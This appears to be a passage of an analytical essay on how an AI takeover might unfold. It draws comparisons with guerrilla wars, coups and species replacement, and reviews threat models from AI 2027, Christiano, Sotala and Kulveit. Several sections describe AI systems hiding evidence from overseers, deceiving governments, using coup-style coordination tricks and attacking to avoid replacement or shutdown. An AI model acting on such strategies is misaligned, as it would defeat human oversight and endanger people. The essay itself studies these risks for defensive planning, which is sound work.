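Mack's reasons why weaker sides sometimes win would give humans little hope in a war against a stronger AI. France could leave Algeria and carry on as before, but an AI that abandoned a takeover might face deletion, and it would have no voters to grow tired of the war. It might give up more easily if it could get most of what it wanted somewhere else, such as in space.

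Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their homes and families unprotected. When British troops captured a Boer capital in South Africa in 1900, the Boer commanders decided to keep fighting partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps. In the Caucasus, Russian forces overcame guerrillas by cutting down the forests that hid them. Arreguín-Toft warns that guerrilla warfare can lead to unacceptable losses against an enemy that shows no restraint or wants to destroy the population.

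He adds that brutality usually fails in the long run if the attacker wants to govern afterwards. This might restrain an AI that still needed human workers.

An AI that could read most messages and recognise most faces might also find it easier to identify its enemies than human soldiers do. Some political scientists partly blame the defeats of modern armies on their reliance on vehicles, because soldiers who rarely walk among local people struggle to tell insurgents from civilians.

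The comparison works better if the AI is the weaker side. People might decide that hunting down an AI that had spread to many countries was too expensive. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." But the guerrillas in Mack's examples won only the right to be left alone. The Algerian rebels drove France out of Algeria but never tried to govern France itself. Small wars therefore suggest that a weak AI could survive and perhaps win concessions, but it would still have to become much stronger to take over the world.

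### Coups as coordination games

A coup can give a small group control of a country without a war. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He argues that a coup is a *coordination game* (each person wants to do what everyone else is doing) rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

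Officers in the middle of a coup often can't tell who is winning, and joining the losing side could get them killed, so they try to guess what other officers will do. Plotters can influence those guesses by seizing the main radio station. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a review of Singh's book, what they broadcast matters as much as having the station. They should announce that they have already won and that everyone important supports them, rather than explain why their cause is just. The announcement may become true if enough officers believe it.

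Suppose a capital has ten army units and the plotters command one of them. None of the other nine commanders will join unless at least five units are already taking part. The plotters announce on the radio that they have five. Four commanders believe this and join, which brings the real total to five. The remaining five telephone their colleagues to check, find that the announcement is now true, and join too. The plotters started with only one unit but have taken over, perhaps without fighting.

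Having more force doesn't guarantee success either. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in Moscow but couldn't persuade everyone that they had won. They gave up within three days, after the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly defied them and some troops hesitated to obey.

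An AI could imitate a president's voice or send each commander a different false message, which coup plotters who seize a radio station cannot do. But soldiers who join a coup normally expect to serve another human government. Few would want to serve an AI, and each would doubt that the others did, so the AI would probably have to hide behind human leaders or appear to be passing on legitimate orders. Governments could make this deception harder by agreeing in advance how to check who gave an order.

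Singh also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have more connections and influence. Similarly, an AI that already passed on orders for a defence ministry would be in a better position than one that had just broken into the ministry's network. Even so, a coup usually gives its leaders control of only one country, and they may still need other countries to recognise or trade with them.

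### Other species

People also compare the relationship between AI and humans to the one between humans and animals. AISafety.info argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because we are smarter, and that we would win even if there were as many chimpanzees as people and they all united against us.

Human dominance over chimpanzees is a good example of a mental advantage outweighing physical strength, but it doesn't show how large the advantage has to be. One person without tools would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee. Humans became dominant by building up knowledge and technology over many generations, whereas an AI could start with most of what we have recorded. People also design AI, and can test it for dangerous behaviour and decide how much power to give it, while chimpanzees could do none of this with humans.

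Goldstein's ants are even weaker than chimpanzees, but people have never tried to wipe them out, because it would be very hard and would gain us little. We destroy their nests when we want to build something in the same place. Ants are easy to harm because they are weak, but how many we harm depends on what else we want to do.

Neanderthals were much closer to us. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. This happened even though the two groups could hurt each other, and modern humans had no common government and probably fought among themselves. The Neanderthals' disappearance suggests that one population can replace a similar one without a decisive battle or a plan. The evidence that they were less intelligent is rather weak, though, and they didn't disappear entirely, since most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthal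 ancestors. One extinction also can't show that a more intelligent population usually replaces its neighbours.

Some optimists point out that species with conflicting interests often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans need bees to pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish and hardly ever think about plankton. Catastrophe is rare in these relationships, so the optimists expect it to be unlikely between humans and AI.

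But most pairs of species barely compete for anything, so counting them makes conflict look unlikely whatever the AI wants. Rainforest animals that lose their habitat to farms are a more relevant comparison if an AI wants land and energy that people are using. Many of those animals die because people are indifferent to them.

The optimists reply that greater ability wouldn't make catastrophe more likely, because an AI would need fewer resources to avoid people as well as to eliminate them. This assumes that both amounts would fall by about the same proportion, which they might not. It also matters how long the AI expects to exist. Suppose eliminating humans would take 100 units of resources once, while avoiding them would take 10 units a year. Elimination would then take fewer resources in total for any AI that expected to exist for more than ten years. Becoming ten times more efficient at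 both wouldn't change that threshold, and the AI might be planning for millions of years.

Cooperation might not leave people in control either. Beekeepers look after their bees, but the bees have no say in where their hives go or how much honey they keep. If an AI treated people this way, they might be safe and even comfortable, but the AI would still have taken over.

The table below compares the main cases. The gap in coordination is the difference in how well each side could act together.

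| Case | Gap in force | Gap in coordination | Outcome | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | 500 Spaniards against millions; roughly even armies at the final siege | Both sides had divisions, but Cortés united many of the Aztecs' enemies | The Aztec Empire fell in about two years | An AI would need allies who trusted it or didn't know they were helping it |
| Pizarro in Peru | 168 soldiers against an empire | A civil war had split the Incas; the Spaniards later fought each other | Spain gained control, but only fully after 40 years | Humanity has no single ruler to capture |
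| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | About 1,000 soldiers, usually outnumbered | Local rulers were rivals | Portugal gained several major ports | Afonso wanted ports, not control of whole societies |
| Vietnam and Algeria | Large advantage for the outside power | The insurgents were more united behind the war | The outside power withdrew | An AI might have nowhere to withdraw to |
| Coups | Plotters often weaker at the start | Plotters try to coordinate undecided officers before the government can | About half succeed | Soldiers expect to serve a human government |
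| Humans and Neanderthals | Uncertain, but humans were probably more numerous | Uncertain | Neanderthals died out, with some interbreeding | Replacement took thousands of years, and nobody planned it |
| Humans and chimpanzees | Overwhelming advantage for humans | Overwhelming advantage for humans | Humans are dominant | Chimpanzees didn't build humans and can't inspect them |

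## Threat models that do not assume a balanced conflict

Two sides can fight on comparable terms only if both know they are in a conflict. An AI that might lose an open fight would have good reason to hide the conflict from people.

An advanced AI might strike without warning, or take control through machines that people had already asked it to run. People might also hand over so many decisions that AI systems ended up in charge without any of those systems planning it. Humans would struggle to fight back in all these cases, but for different reasons, so a defence that works in one case may be useless in another.

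### A sudden strike

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned AI, Agent-5, which joins with its Chinese rival to design a successor called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 secretly releases biological weapons in major cities, and most people die within hours, too quickly for anyone to fight a war.

The strike comes very late in the story. By then robots run a huge economy of their own, and Consensus-1 has effectively captured governments and the media. It has waited because gaining more power made its victory more certain. For an AI this patient, a surprise attack is the last step of a takeover it has almost completed.

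An AI that struck earlier would run a greater risk of discovery. Suppose an attack needed 12 separate preparations, such as buying equipment or getting into a building, and each had an independent 5% chance of giving the plan away. The chance that at least one would do so is about 46%. The AI also couldn't rehearse the whole attack, and human defences might be better by the time it struck, as Buterin argues in his reply to AI 2027. But a discovery would help only if people understood what they had found and could still act on it.

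A collapse could be just as sudden without anyone planning it. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano describes a world that relies on many AI systems, some of which have learned during training to seek influence. They behave well while doing so gains them influence. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together, and they then have less reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes the first failures, which then cause other systems to fail.

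Christiano expects obvious destruction in this case, but thinks people might find it hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown of complicated machinery, so they might not realize they had an opponent. Manual backups for power, water and communications would help whether or not an AI had planned the collapse, but Christiano warns that reducing society's dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive.

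### Control from the inside

The leader of a coup has to win soldiers over, or at least persuade them not to resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. Automation would remove this obstacle, because an AI that already ran a country's drones and communications wouldn't need many soldiers to join it.

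Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that the machines don't carry it out. They panic and order a response, but the response depends on the same machines. Some critics think accounts like this sound too gentle. If those machines include the world's most powerful weapons, the AI has overwhelming force, whether or not it ever uses that force.

AI 2027 describes how an AI might get into this position. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom because a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. Agent-5 has worked out what evidence would alarm the company's oversight committee and makes sure none appears. Senior officials come to rely on it for hours every day. It then convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments give their AIs a larger role in their armed forces. The AIs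 later design a peace deal that secretly serves their own goals.

In AI 2027, the AI system Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but it holds back because humans could probably still switch it off. It instead works as a trusted adviser and mostly follows the rules. AI 2027 claims the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong, since governments hear from thousands of lobbyists without giving any of them control of an army. The story is more convincing if Agent-5's advice is much better than anyone else's and officials fear losing to China without it.

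An AI might not need formal power. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) gives the example of an AI that officially only advises a company. If its advice has never been wrong, employees may fear losing their jobs for ignoring it. The AI then makes the decisions, although the company's rules still assign them to people.

Slow adoption might give people time to notice what was happening. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* estimates how long it would take AI to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. But an AI wouldn't need to do half of all knowledge jobs to gain control of a government. In AI 2027, for example, the most powerful members of Congress and senior military leaders get access to Agent-5 before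 the public does.

Competition between companies might also help. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind it. Officials in such a world could compare advice from several AIs, although the AIs might agree to mislead them. Governments could also regularly order automated military units to stand down, to check that they obey. These drills would catch an AI that often disobeyed but not one that obeyed until it was ready to take over.

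### A gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces.

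States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. If it paid everyone a generous income to replace their lost wages, people would rely on the state for their living, but it would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people are still well off but have lost most of their influence. Suppose people receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output grows to 1,000 and their income doubles to 120, their share falls from 60% to 12%. They are richer, but businesses run by AI can outbid them for land and energy. If land and energy prices rose faster than incomes, people might struggle to meet their basic needs during an economic boom. Kulveit and colleagues call this *absolute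 disempowerment*.

People might not agree that anything had gone wrong. Christiano expects AI to be especially good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes. A police force could reach that goal by suppressing complaints. Citizens might vaguely sense a problem, but the official figures would look excellent and many people would be getting richer. The conflict would have no clear beginning, and there might be nobody to fight.

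Whether this is a one-sided takeover depends on which stage one considers. Early on, people could stop it by voting, striking or boycotting certain companies. Later they might have no way left to put pressure on anyone.

But people might resist while they still can. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the problem while leaving out feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals who now fear for their jobs may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, which would make a permanent worldwide loss of control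 less likely.

These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The textile workers didn't stop mechanisation, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Timing would matter a lot, because a general strike is a powerful threat when people do most of the work, but employers might hardly notice one if people did only 5%. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that AI would help states predict and prevent protests, and that countries that resisted automation would fall behind those that didn't.

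Resistance could lead to open conflict among humans rather than between humanity and AI. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before it arrives. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI companies, facing people who have lost their jobs or independence. The two sides might be quite evenly matched, and an AI could gain from the fighting whichever side won.

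A gradual decline could also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that slowly weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. People might blame that event, although society could have survived it before being weakened.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the *point of no return*, when people can no longer do much to change the outcome. He thinks it could come years before AI has political control.

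In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon release their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. In another, much weaker AIs make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their progress. In a third, persuasion tools make politics so tribal that nobody can get governments to take AI risk seriously, even though the tools themselves might be unable to take over anything.

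In AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. This point of no return is easy to miss because the economy is growing fast and people are unusually optimistic. The strike comes about two and a half years later, so a government that waited for a hostile act would respond too late.

Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by the influence of people who work to reduce AI risk. They could lose their influence before humanity as a whole does, since governments could still change course after an accident even if these people had lost the argument. He also accepts that influence might fade over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. Critics think influence is normally lost gradually and that talking about a single date hides this. Planners can avoid some of this difficulty by asking which decisions would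 be hard to reverse, such as giving an AI control of weapons.

### An AI that would probably lose

A patient AI might wait until it was almost certain to win, but some AIs couldn't wait that long. Sotala defines a *major strategic advantage* as a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By catastrophic he means serious worldwide harm and at least ten million deaths, or about one in every 800 people alive. An AI could cause this much harm and still have almost no chance of ruling the world.

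Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If its chance of success is 5%, an attempt has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = 5. An attempt is better than waiting if the AI values waiting at less than 5.

The threat of replacement can make waiting worth very little. Suppose the AI would gain 20 from years of ordinary work if its developers kept it running, and attacking now has an expected value between 4 and 6. If the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that they will replace it first, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it does better to attack. If the chance of replacement were 70%, waiting would be worth 6, and it would do better to keep working.

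Sotala points out that rival AIs can also give an AI reason to attack before it is likely to win. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance next year. If it is 90% sure that another AI will act first and ruin its plans, waiting gives it only a 4% chance, so it should attack now.

People would win 95% of such fights, but they could still suffer terrible losses. If one in five failed attempts killed ten million people, an attempt would kill 1.9 million people on average, not counting deaths from successful attempts. If 20 different AIs each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%, though people would probably tighten their security after the first attempt. But Sotala warns that a catastrophe could also damage institutions and make planning harder, leaving the world less able to handle the next AI that got out of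 control.

The 5% example assumes that the AI cares only about the average outcome. In his 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei doubts that real AI models pursue a single narrow goal so consistently. He says researchers at his company, Anthropic, have found a wide range of humanlike motives in them. An AI that disliked violence or placed only a modest value on ruling the world would have less reason to gamble. Amodei doesn't think this makes AI safe, since strange motives could also lead to destructive behaviour.

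If an AI gambles on an attack, people are more likely to notice the conflict. Open attacks are therefore most likely to come from AIs that are desperate and probably too weak to win, while stronger ones wait. Humans might defeat several of these weaker AIs and wrongly conclude that they could defeat any AI.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear in a new country in about 2027. They can take ten mental actions for each one we take. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and answers that the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

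The comparison to a country of geniuses conveys numbers and speed well. Fifty million people who thought ten times faster than us could do as much thinking as 500 million at normal speed. Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for speeds of 10 to 100 times ours, so they could match as many as 5 billion people, although slow experiments and machines would delay some of the work. The comparison also shows why a government should worry before it has proof of hostile intentions. Amodei sees dangers besides war, too. He thinks a peaceful country of geniuses could still cause mass unemployment, and that a dictator could use an obedient one to seize power.

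The comparison with a country is more misleading about territory. The AI would run in data centres owned by companies, on land governed by existing states. At first this would make it weaker than a country, because its owners could switch it off without an invasion. Later this might make the AI harder to fight, because its copies could be running the banks, hospitals and power stations of the countries it threatened.

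The geniuses would also work alongside humans rather than form a separate population. Amodei's adviser studies them from outside, but a real adviser might ask one of them to write the assessment. In AI 2027, copies of Agent-5 run on secure government computers and advise the officials who would have to decide whether to shut it down.

Everyone can see an army cross a border, but investigators might have to search enormous numbers of records to tell whether AI copies that give advice, trade shares and write software were hostile. Governments might also find nobody to negotiate with. A country usually has leaders who can sign a treaty and make their citizens obey it, but AI copies might have no leader, or might not all want the same thing. Amodei himself warns that the geniuses could have an extremely wide range of motives.

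He thinks the best objection to his comparison is that the geniuses would have no bodies. Like Karnofsky, he replies that they could control robots remotely, but they would still need human workers until there were enough robots to replace them.

An advanced AI would be more like fifty million contractors who already worked in every ministry and power company than like a foreign country. Governments are used to foreign countries as opponents and know how to deter them.

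### Deterrence and deals

Deterrence works by making an attack worth less to the AI than waiting, which is easiest while the AI still needs people or they can still switch it off. In AI 2027, deterrence stops Agent-5 from attempting a coup, but Agent-5 uses the extra time to gain more control with people's help. Deterrence is therefore most useful if people use that time to reduce the AI's power or make it safe.

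Threats are much less useful against an AI that already expects deletion, because it will lose everything whether it waits or attacks and fails. An offer might work better. In the 5% example, a promise worth 6 to the AI would make waiting the better choice, as long as the AI believed it. The same promise would not stop an AI with a 90% chance of success, for which an attack would be worth 90. As the AI gets stronger, the bargaining range moves in its favour and the offer needed to prevent an attack gets larger.

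AI systems might also learn to deter humans. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines AIs setting up a headquarters on land and servers that officially belong to human allies. Like many small countries today, they could gather enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack. The threat might look ambiguous while the AIs were still weak enough to defeat. If governments waited, whichever side was growing faster would gain the advantage.

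Planners who assumed too early that AI couldn't be deterred would miss the chance to make offers while they were easy to make. They might also help cause the conflict they feared. Jedlička compares this to a solvent bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, an AI whose developers treated every capable system as a future traitor would expect to gain little by waiting and have more reason to attack.

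### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer takes extra precautions. Someone who pictures a fight between equals might set the threshold at the point where an AI could win. That threshold would not require extra precautions for a model that had almost no chance of taking over the world but a one in ten chance of killing ten million people if it tried.

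Sotala suggests asking how good an AI would have to be at a particular skill to be dangerous. He concentrates on cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulating people. An AI could be dangerous in one of these areas and poor at everything else, so a low average score on a wide range of tests might not show that it is safe.

How dangerous an AI is also depends on the world around it. The same skill with biological weapons is more dangerous if countries are bad at detecting and treating disease. Access matters as well as ability, since a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. Developers would therefore need to review their thresholds when defences changed or when they gave a model new powers, even if the model stayed the same.

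Assuming too early that capable AI is unbeatable could push thresholds too low. Developers might withhold models that could find flaws in software or help doctors spot an outbreak, which would leave people less able to defend themselves. Thresholds based on harm avoid part of this problem, because they require someone to specify what damage a model could do and how.

### Warning signs

An evenly matched enemy might reveal itself by building up its forces, but Christiano expects scattered failures to come first. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid shutdown. People could learn from these failures, but if they were good at stopping small ones early, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed the public. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing details of small failures,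 including harmless ones.

Karnofsky expects some warnings too, but he doubts they would be enough. Before a revolution, people who oppose the government mostly avoid attacks that are sure to fail. Once they see a chance to act together, they can quickly go from peace to open fighting. Warnings can also lose their effect. In AI 2027, people remember earlier predictions of disaster that didn't come true, so they dismiss the few critics who notice that Agent-5 is gathering power.

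Detecting a gradual loss of human influence would need different measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how much popular culture it produces. They also want statistics on AI's share of GDP, separate from those on labour and capital. These figures could show people losing influence even if no AI had done anything hostile. But a government could not tell from any one figure when to act, and companies that profited from automation would probably argue for waiting.

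Planners should draw different conclusions from a year without suspicious incidents depending on how capable the AI is. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is plotting against them, and that a harmless model would have a 90% chance of getting through the year without an incident. If a plotting model of moderate ability would have only a 50% chance, a year without incidents should lower their estimate that the model is plotting to about 6%. If the model were a superintelligence that never slipped up, the same year should raise their estimate slightly, to about 11%. Planners who wrongly assumed they were facing the superintelligence would ignore useful evidence that a weaker model was safe.

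*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that people concerned about AI spend too little effort on failures in which humans respond very badly. In one case at OpenAI, a software bug reversed the reward in a model's training, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text it should have avoided. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. An alarm could have woken someone in time to stop it, and an alarm might also catch a dangerous AI that wasn't clever enough to hide.

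### When to prepare

If people can lose control before they see an attack, they need to prepare while AI still looks useful and mostly harmless. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. A defence that takes five years to build has a 50% chance of being too late, compared with 20% for one that takes two years. A simple defence built soon may therefore be worth more than a better one built later.

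Governments could also try to slow AI down. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. More time with AI near the human level would let researchers study systems they could still control. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* guessed that three years of work with such systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. That reduction would depend on researchers using the time well.

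A government can prepare early without assuming that AI is already unbeatable. That assumption could lead it to put all its effort into prevention and have no plan for defeating a weak AI that attacked out of desperation. It might also take a drastic step on poor evidence, such as bombing a rival's data centres, and start a war between humans. If it thought the point of no return had passed, it might give up while it still had a chance.

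Some preparations would be useful whether the AI was weak or strong. Governments could keep weapons under separate human control, maintain manual backups for essential services and make sure they could shut down a data centre quickly. These measures would limit the damage from a desperate AI and make it harder for a patient one to gain control from the inside. Governments would have to put them in place before officials came to depend on an AI that could advise against doing so.
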